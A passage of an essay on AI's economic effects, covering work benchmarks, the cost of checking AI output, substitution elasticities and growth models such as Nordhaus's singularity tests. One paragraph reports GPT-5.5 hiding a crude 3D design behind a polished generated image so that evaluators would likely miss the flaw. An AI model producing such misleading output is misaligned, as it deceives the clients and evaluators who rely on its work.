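| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 69% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 83% |
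| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 92% |

When AI improves fairly steadily at the parts of a project, its ability to finish whole projects seems to leap suddenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of steady improvement on smaller tasks. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. The results showed a broad, continuous rise, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. This is the best evidence that the range of tasks AI can do is widening, though the study covered only tasks that language models could plausibly attempt.

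When the Center for AI Safety announced the November result, it said that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling rate is right for the past year, but a score of 41.3% can double only once more, to 82.6%, because it cannot exceed 100%. The index also excludes physical work and projects that require talking to the client, so the score does not measure the share of all remote work that AI can do.

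### Why the three measures disagree

In late 2025, models performed nearly as well as professionals on GDPval but failed almost all of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to differences in the tasks' content and context. The measures also differ in who decides what counts as success.

| Measure | Kind of work | What counts as success | Best published result |
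| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Office tasks with full instructions | An expert finds the model's work as good as a professional's, or better | About 74% of comparisons |
| Time horizons | Mostly software, with clear goals | Usually, the result passes an automatic check | Tasks of about a work week, half the time |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects in many media | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept it | 41.3% of projects |

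The choice of judge can greatly change a score. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people about older AI models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of the design. The 3D design was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed the difference.

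Outside software, the time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take people longer, which the time-horizon curve cannot represent. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but in July they still could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, though a professional can sometimes do either quickly. A model therefore has no single horizon for all work, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

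None of the three covers a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark. They expect higher scores to go along with more useful AI, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to imply that AI could take over a digital profession. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in November. None met the standard that the group expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 had just passed two fifths of the freelance projects. One research group's work is a small and demanding sample, but the result fits an experiment on GDPval by Patwardhan and colleagues. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled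 to work out the missing context. Employees have to work out missing context throughout the day. For example, a claims handler may have to find out which policy applies and what the customer is really asking before she can write a decision letter.

### AI at work, with people watching

AI now beats the experts at forecasting hurricanes. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted storm strength about as well. The center has used AI models since June 2025, so its forecasters had AI guidance too. People still decide the official forecast, as the title of AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still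 call the shots* (November 2026) indicates.

On 5 October, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Supervision is meant to decrease in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm it can do. The pilot is too new to show whether the AI prescribes well, but it is a sensible way to find out, because each reduction in checking follows a period of closer checking.

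Translating a large program is a much longer and more open task. Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. No engineer could read that much code closely at that speed, so the supervision must have relied heavily on automatic checks. Translation suits such checks unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Deciding what a new product should do would have been harder to delegate.

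### The price of the work and the price of checking it

Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 now will cost under $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. Some prices have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

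For many office tasks, though, the price of AI hardly matters any more. On GDPval, a task costs $361 if a professional does it. GPT-5 did it for about 76 cents, but someone has to check the result, which takes an average of 109 minutes and costs $86. Suppose the checker accepts GPT-5's work 39% of the time, its success rate in the study, and otherwise does the task from scratch:

*Cost with AI = $0.76 + $86 + (61% × $361) ≈ $307*

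Although the AI is 474 times cheaper than the professional, using it saves only 15%. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so checking and redoing its work took longer than doing the task without AI. If the price of GPT-5 fell 13-fold, the cost per task would drop by about 70 cents. If its success rate rose to 74%, the cost would drop to about $181, half the cost of a professional working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this method doesn't count the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can far exceed the cost of the task. The method also slightly understates the benefit of using AI, because it ignores the time people spend reviewing each other's work.

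Prices matter more for large projects. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each freelance project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $360. A 13-fold fall in price would reduce that to less than $30, excluding the cost of checking the work. But buyers who want the newest abilities don't get the full benefit of falling prices, as Fable 5 was more expensive to run than the other models and needed three times their budget.

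### How "specialised" changed its meaning

The first part of the weak claim is that AI does *specialised* tasks. When the best systems were narrow, "specialised" described a limit on them, and each automated task was a separate engineering project. DeepMind's hurricane model is still specialised in this sense.

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model. It finishes software tasks that take people a week and passes about a fifth of the freelance projects, which come from a range of trades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, after the model had helped to solve long-open problems. Claude, the family of models that translated Bun, tops the freelance index and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is also general-purpose. Such systems now do specialised tasks, meaning tasks that a person would need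 years of training to do. In the Utah pilot, the AI's role is specialised because the rules limit it to a short list of treatments.

The range of tasks that narrow systems could perform grew about as fast as engineers could build and train new ones. But a single new general model can improve at thousands of tasks at once, including tasks its developers never considered. Mertens and colleagues found this kind of broad rise.

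### Is the weak claim now too weak?

Deep Blue made the statement "AI does some specialised tasks that used to take human intelligence" true in 1997, so it hardly describes what has changed since. A more accurate description of 2026 would be that general AI systems do a large and fast-growing share of the computer work that someone can specify clearly, often as well as a trained professional.

AI's limits now seem to depend on how clearly a task can be specified. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Mathematics is ideal because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. Zvi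 Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, and the checker can confirm that the shorter version still works. Open-ended research has no comparable check, and Kapoor and colleagues found AI much weaker there.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR had suggested earlier that month that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, so models may be able to help research a great deal without being able to direct it.

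AI is also improving at work that no program can reliably mark. The best score on the freelance projects rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, though the automated judge failed to mark them reliably. These projects come with a brief, whereas the evidence of weakness comes from work where the model must decide what is worth doing or fill in what it hasn't been told. Much of that evidence comes from a few research organisations whose standards may be unusually high.

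If that weakness lasts, people will still have to decide what to ask for and judge the results. On GDPval's figures, if someone spent 109 minutes checking each product, even a model that never failed would make a professional only about three and a half times as fast. Checking only a weekly sample, as in the last stage of the Utah pilot, would remove most of that limit, but the model's mistakes would have to be rare and minor enough for people to leave most of its work unread.

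## Whether machine intelligence can substitute for everything else production needs

When one thing that production needs becomes nearly free, output depends more and more on whatever is still scarce, such as people's time to check AI's work, skilled manual work, machines, energy or land. As Nordhaus puts it, "the economy does not run on bits alone", and people need physical goods such as food. If thinking becomes nearly free, output could soar or stall, depending on how well thinking can substitute for the other things production needs. The positions differ most on this technical question.

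### Two economies with a thousand times more computing

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 5% more computing per worker, so their spending on computing falls by about 5% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, they use about 12.5% more, and relative spending rises by about 2.5%. If it is 1, the lower price and the greater use cancel out, and relative spending stays the same. An input that gets cheaper therefore takes a larger share of spending only if the elasticity is above 1.

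The difference looks small but becomes enormous when one input keeps growing. Suppose output *Y* comes from information capital *K* (computers, software and the like) and labour *L*:

*Y* = [0.5*K*ʳ + 0.5*L*ʳ]^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/elasticity

Labour stays at 1. Information capital also starts at 1, so output is 1 and the wage is 0.5. The table shows what happens as information capital grows.

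| Elasticity | Output when *K* = 10 | Output when *K* = 1,000 | Capital's share when *K* = 1,000 | Wage when *K* = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | 50% | 15.8 |
| 1.25 | 3.61 | 95.8 | 80% | 19.2 |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can never more than double, however much computing the economy has. The first tenfold increase in information capital produces most of that gain, and the next hundredfold increase raises output by only a tenth. At an elasticity of 1.25, the same thousandfold increase raises output almost a hundredfold.

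The wage is almost ten times higher in the third economy than in the first, even though workers' share of income is only a fifth, compared with nearly all of it in the first. Pay can rise quickly while labour's share of income falls, as long as machines are imperfect substitutes for people.

### Nordhaus's growth model

Nordhaus builds a growth model around this relationship. In the model, people save a constant fraction of output and invest it in information capital, which also becomes more productive every year. Everything else that production needs counts as labour.

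*Growth of output = capital's share × (growth of information capital + growth of its productivity) + labour's share × growth of labour*

If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero. Computers keep improving, but the improvements add less and less to output, and output per person eventually stops growing. If the elasticity is 1, capital's share never changes and growth settles at a constant rate. That rate is 5% a year if capital's share is one third, the workforce is constant and information capital becomes 10% more productive each year.

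If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. Output then depends almost entirely on information capital, which the economy can produce more of. Each unit yields 10% more than it did the year before, and people invest a fixed fraction of what it yields, so the capital stock grows at an increasing rate. That rate eventually doubles about every seven years. Growth accelerates because labour no longer limits it. The model assumes the 10% improvement and doesn't include machines designing better machines.

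Nordhaus simulated this case with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and productivity gains of 10% a year, all in capital. Growth takes off only after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200% a year by year 80. The worked example suggests why the takeoff takes so long. At this elasticity, effective information capital has to increase about a thousandfold to raise capital's share from 50% to 80%. Growth in the simulation passes 20% a year at roughly that share. If capital improves more slowly, the wait is much longer.

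The elasticity of 1.25 and the 70 years are illustrations, not estimates. But the simulation shows that an economy heading for explosive growth can still match the weak claim for decades.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that progress in some industries makes others more expensive, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. A hairdresser today cuts hair about as fast as one did in 1950 but earns far more, because otherwise she would leave for an industry where machines have raised pay. Haircuts therefore become more expensive compared with televisions. If people still want haircuts, a growing share of their spending goes to the industry that isn't improving.

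Nordhaus illustrates the effect on growth with an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. People start by spending half their money on each. Productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so consumption grows by 5% a year at first. If the two goods are poor substitutes, spending shifts to handicrafts and growth falls towards zero. If they are good substitutes, spending shifts to information and growth rises towards 10%. Nordhaus calls the second case "Baumol's cost euphoria". Even this case can't produce a singularity, because consumption never grows faster than the fastest-growing industry. In American data he found a weak form of the first case, Baumol's cost disease, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

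### Steady growth from automating nearly everything

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply Baumol's idea to tasks. They assume an economy with many tasks, some done by people and the rest by capital, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. They write that growth may then be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

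Automation affects capital's share of income in two opposite ways. When machines take over another task, capital earns income from it, so its share rises. But as capital becomes more plentiful, the output of automated tasks gets cheaper, and people don't buy proportionately more of it, so capital's share falls. Both effects occurred in farming, where machines took over most of the work and food then became a small part of the economy.

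In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy grows at a steady rate. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about a third, so workers still earn about two thirds of all income, even though the tasks they do shrink towards nothing. This is one solution to the puzzle left by Zeira's model, of how a century of automation could leave growth and capital's share roughly stable. But the result depends on the pattern of automation they chose, and they say economists don't know enough to choose one with confidence.

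This model doesn't quite imply that bottlenecks keep growth low. Suppose people do every task at first. Machines then take over some tasks and do them in unlimited quantities, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Tasks automated | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
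| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

An elasticity of zero means that every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, as in the insurance office where machines did part of the work on each claim. Even then, automating 95% of tasks raises output twentyfold. At an elasticity of 0.3, it raises output 72-fold, and if the automation took 50 years, growth would average about 9% a year. An elasticity below 1 limits how far output can rise while the set of automated tasks stays the same, but we can infer little from it about how fast output grows while machines are taking over more tasks.

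The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity. In this model, once capital is plentiful, the annual growth rate of output equals the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year divided by 1 minus the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow 2% a year.

### What economists know about the elasticity

Nordhaus reviewed earlier studies and recent American data and concluded that the elasticity between capital and labour was close to 1 and could not be reliably distinguished from 1. He wrote that "the data speak softly if at all" on the number that matters most in his model. He found signs that the elasticity for information capital alone was above 1, although the elasticity for computing equipment may have fallen below 1 since 2000.

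Other economists have since put the figure lower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite a literature review with an average estimate of 0.3, a recent study with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7, and another with estimates of about 0.4 to 0.5. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, used data from nine industries in 12 countries and estimated 0.54 for capital and labour, and 0.39 for software and all other inputs combined.

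These figures combine substitution within tasks and substitution between tasks, as Bontadini and colleagues explain. Software can replace a claims handler, perhaps perfectly, in writing an insurer's decision letter, but no number of letters can replace a phone call to the customer. Substitution within a task determines who does it, while substitution between tasks determines whether the remaining human work holds back the rest of production. Economists would need data on individual tasks to separate the two, but national statistics are recorded only by industry.

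Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity of substitution between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour. When wages rise, firms also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3.

They also look at the share of income that goes to computers. Computing power has become vastly more plentiful and cheaper, so if the elasticity were above 1, that share should be growing. In American businesses it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. This is good evidence that computers have not been close substitutes for everything else. It is weaker evidence about AI, partly because firms now rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and official statistics treat the rent as an everyday expense.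 Bontadini and colleagues find that the income share of software, including research on software and AI, has risen sharply since 2017. Most of that rise was in the software industry, so it may reflect changes at software firms more than changes in how everyone else uses software.

All of this evidence comes from technologies that could do little thinking, yet models of AI and growth mostly use figures drawn from it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that such models set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labour in general. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of developing economies, found no direct estimate for AI in Latin America and tried values from 0.8 to 1.6, a range that allows for both slowing growth and takeoff.

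The few estimates of the elasticity for AI itself are inconclusive. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the elasticity between tasks at 1.17 with a standard error of 1.64, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to above 4. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, in which a firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and then a small cost each time it uses it. The elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below it as automation deepens, so an estimate from the first few years of AI might be misleadingly high. In that model, cheaper computing raises output by only about 7% by 2075, according to the paper's project page, though the figure covers computer vision alone.

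Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI companies can make up for a shortage of computing power with more researchers. They collected figures on pay, staff numbers and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so a company with many automated researchers and no new chips could still make rapid progress.

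But an experiment on a leading model needs far more computing than it did in 2014, because the models are much larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of raw computing power. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than pay, and the estimated elasticity is about zero. In that case, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both results rest on the same 27 observations and on the assumption that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training. They differ only in what counts as an input, and the data aren't enough to determine which choice is right. Much depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models, because if they are, clever researchers could get by with less computing.

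Part of the difficulty may be that economists are comparing the wrong things. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) object to treating AI as just another form of capital, because AI can grow at the speed of computing, which is faster than factories can grow. In *Intelligence saturation*, a summary of the work, Kording says that economists should also divide the economy into an intelligence part, which includes anything people can do purely by processing information, and a physical part. The elasticity between those two parts would be the one that matters for AI. Estimates for capital and labour don't measure it, because capital and labour each contain some of both parts.

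### How much weak links slow growth

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard operation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well speed up growth, but he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

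Jones and Tonetti estimate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. Making its tasks infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. They assume that cognitive work that can be done remotely makes up half of all paid labour, or a third of the economy. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3.

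The calculation behind that figure holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, as if nobody who lost cognitive work took up anything else. If the replaced workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double and the gain would be much larger.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain if replaced workers do nothing else | Gain if they all move to the remaining human tasks |
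| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 18% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% |

An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the last column is an upper limit for the short run. Still, the table shows how much the estimates depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI. Even the smallest figure is many times the 1.1% to 1.6% that Acemoglu expects AI to add to output over ten years, because he assumes much less automation.

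Historical evidence supports the idea that gains come from automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, and only improved the machines on tasks already automated, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Improving machines on the same tasks soon brings little further growth because the tasks not yet automated, the weak links, limit total output.

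Nobody has records of which tasks machines did in each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. From its answers, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1 points.

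The forecasts come from a model in which automation also speeds up research. Two versions of the model, both with the same low elasticity, serve as extremes. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines at first take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, starting at about 4% of remaining tasks a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

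So weak links slow an explosion but don't necessarily prevent one. The exact figures are not very reliable. In an earlier draft, the gain in 2060 was 19%. Bayesian Investor's review, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), describes a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones expects.

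Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the model's assumption that each new idea raises productivity in a fixed pattern across all tasks. He argues that inventors should be expected to concentrate on weak links, because these are expensive and whoever removes one can make a fortune. He also suggests adding a stock of AI workers that investment can increase, as Erdil and Besiroglu do. He doubts that figures drawn from the last 40 years will hold if AI changes how research is done.

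Coey is right about the incentive, but inventors have had a similar one for decades, because the cost disease keeps making care and repairs more expensive. Many of those tasks have still proved hard to automate. AI would change this if it made automating them easier, not just more profitable.

### The last tasks, robots included

Automating almost every task has a very different long-run effect on growth from automating every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines can do every task, labour no longer limits output, and growth explodes. But in the version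 of the model that continues the historical pattern, the two outcomes are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of steady growth which one the economy was heading for.

There is a good economic argument that the last tasks will go too, if machines are able to do them at all. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe robots that can do any work but are too expensive to use. As the economy accumulates capital, wages rise while the price of a robot stays the same, and at some point robots become worth building. From then on people and robots are interchangeable, even though no new invention has appeared and the elasticity between capital and labour was exactly 1 until that point. In their model, robots pay once

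*capital per worker > price of a robot × capital's share ÷ labour's share*

Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. If capital receives a third of income, a robot that could do everything an average worker does would already be worth building at any price below about $850,000. The real limit is lower because a robot would wear out sooner than capital such as office buildings. Even so, firms lack such robots today because nobody can build them, not because they would be too expensive.

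*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing work into bottleneck work, which growth can't do without, and supplementary work, which it can. The paper assumes that AI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. As computing grows, machines take over all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work, and output then grows in line with computing. Tasks that people keep only because customers prefer a human, such as those of athletes and priests, therefore need not limit the production of other goods, such as houses. If people spend a growing share of their income on those human services, though, measured growth will slow, as Baumol's argument predicts.

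*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions the assumption. It describes Restrepo as defining a task as a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of the task, or the value of doing a little more of it, does too. If the value grows without limit, it eventually exceeds any finite cost of automation, so machines take over the task. The argument fails if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, or if computing power stops growing before the value gets high enough. In the second case, a large but finite cost is enough to keep people doing the work.

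Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard for them. This is a good reason to expect physical work to be automated late, but a much weaker reason to think that any physical task is impossible to automate, since human bodies already do all of them with ordinary matter and modest energy. The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

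Once robots do all the work, natural resources are the most obvious remaining limit. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite this limit rarely say how much growth it would allow. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. That answers the objection for thinking, but physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to lift steel or heat a furnace.

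Trammell and Korinek calculate how fast the whole economy could grow if robots replaced labour. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and everything else is 1, the growth formula from Zeira's model still holds, with natural resources' 5% share replacing labour's two thirds. Technical progress of 1% a year would then give growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

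This result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs. If resources are harder to replace than the calculation assumes, their share of income will rise as machines multiply, and they will eventually limit growth as labour does now. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. The small share of income that goes to resources supports their view, but economists measured that share in an economy growing at a few percent a year, and it may not stay small if growth is much faster.

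## What growth, productivity and capital data show

If machines are becoming good substitutes for people, output per hour should eventually grow faster, and a larger share of income should go to the owners of machines. In the United States, capital's share of income is now at a record high, but it has been rising since about 2001. Output per hour has grown at the same average rate since late 2019 as it has since 1947. There is more evidence of an investment boom than of a change in growth.

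### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" that would show whether growth was slowing, holding steady or accelerating. He took six tests from his growth model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Why it would point to a singularity | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Growth can take off only if capital can replace labour | Ambiguous |
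| Accelerating productivity growth | A sharp rise in growth is what defines an economic singularity | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Income moves to the owners of machines as machines replace workers | Positive, but a singularity is about 100 years away |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Information capital multiplies as it gets more productive | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Investment shifts to the capital that improves fastest | Positive, but a singularity is more than 100 years away |
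| Accelerating productivity outside information technology | It would reveal gains from computers that the statistics miss | Negative |

The productivity test had the clearest result. Growth in total factor productivity rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and fell sharply after 1970. It averaged 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. Nordhaus warns that even faster productivity growth would prove little by itself, since many things besides computers can raise productivity.

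Nordhaus got the two dates in the table by extending trends, an exercise he calls primitive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so he expected it to reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

Eleven more years of data have hardly moved that date. Labour received a little over 64% of output in 2001 and 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Capital's share, defined here as everything that doesn't go to labour, therefore rose from about 36% to 47%, or 0.44 percentage points a year. At Nordhaus's rate, it would reach 80% in another 70 years. The share can't rise in a straight line for ever because it can't exceed 100%, but an S-shaped curve through the same two points gives a similar answer, just over 80 years.

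Both calculations assume, perhaps wrongly, that capital will keep accumulating at its past pace. At the elasticity of 1.25 that Nordhaus used in his simulation, effective capital per worker would have to grow about 1,900-fold to raise capital's share from 47% to 80%. That would take 79 years if effective capital grows by 10% a year, but less than 19 years at 50%. Computing power for AI could plausibly grow that fast for a while, though computers are only a small part of all capital.

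Nordhaus's conclusion is slightly more cautious in the published article than in the 2017 draft. Nordhaus (2021) calls it "tentative" and adds that the tests can give early warning. Summaries of the article disagree about which tests it contains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research group that now runs its own version of the scoreboard, lists the same six as the draft. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists falling prices of capital goods and accelerating wages instead of substitutability and mismeasurement. Capital goods outside computing were getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing, so most of the tests on either list count against an approaching singularity.

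People in that discussion accepted the results as some evidence against an early singularity but thought Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data. One of them thought the chance of a singularity by 2100 was probably below 50% on economic arguments alone, but added that a singularity even a century away would be among the most important facts about the future. Others have started from forecasts of AI and reached much earlier dates. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* cites a draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 50% chance that AI would drive world growth to 20% or 30% a year by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100. Cotra expects a new technology to break the trends that Nordhaus extended, so growth data from before that technology exists can't settle the disagreement.

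### Growth that the statistics miss

Nordhaus uses his sixth test to answer Hal Varian's argument that official statistics overlook much of what digital technology produces. He agrees that they understate growth in several sectors, and mobile phones are a clear example. But he points out that errors in measuring products that businesses buy from each other are partly offset elsewhere in the data. If an insurer's software becomes twice as good and the improvement isn't recorded in the statistics, the insurer handles more claims with the same recorded inputs, so the gain appears as higher productivity in insurance. If computers were causing a hidden boom, total factor productivity should therefore have accelerated in the industries that use them. Nordhaus found no such broad acceleration up to 2014.

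The test works well for business software but misses free services that go straight to households, such as maps or a chatbot that helps a child with homework, because they don't raise any industry's measured output. It could therefore miss a modest acceleration. For it to miss one extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years, the uncounted output would have to reach about a tenth of everything the economy produces, which is large but conceivable. People would surely notice growth of 20% a year, because uncounted output would have to overtake all counted output within about five years for the test to miss it.

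Generative AI may also create a new form of this measurement problem. Software prices have risen, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, suggests that part of the rise may reflect added AI features. If a program costs 10% more because it does 10% more, the price of the same service hasn't changed, but statisticians who miss the improvement will record the increase as inflation rather than growth.

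### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

*Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) uses three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of information capital. It omits substitutability because nobody produces timely, consistent estimates of it. It also omits growth missing from the official accounts because there is no regular data on it, but the researchers plan to add their own measure.

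They dropped the capital-output ratio because they aren't sure which way it should move. It might rise early, if capital piles up before automation raises output much, then fall later as each machine produces more. Nordhaus expected a rise because he measures capital by what it can do, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.25, a thousandfold increase in effective capital raised output 96-fold, so the ratio rose about tenfold. In the same economy, the ratio could fall if capital were measured without adjusting for the quality of the machines.

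The researchers then added other series to make 12 indicators. They included interest rates because people who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates. They included energy because fast growth would probably need a lot of it. Perhaps the most useful addition is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. For a laptop, that chain includes the factory that assembles it, the chipmaker and the mine that supplies the metals. If the share for electronics reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid human work, which is the economic feedback loop in its pure form.

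The tracker grades each indicator by comparing its recent values with its behaviour before 2020:

1. The researchers fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how far the indicator strays from the trend and how long it takes to return.
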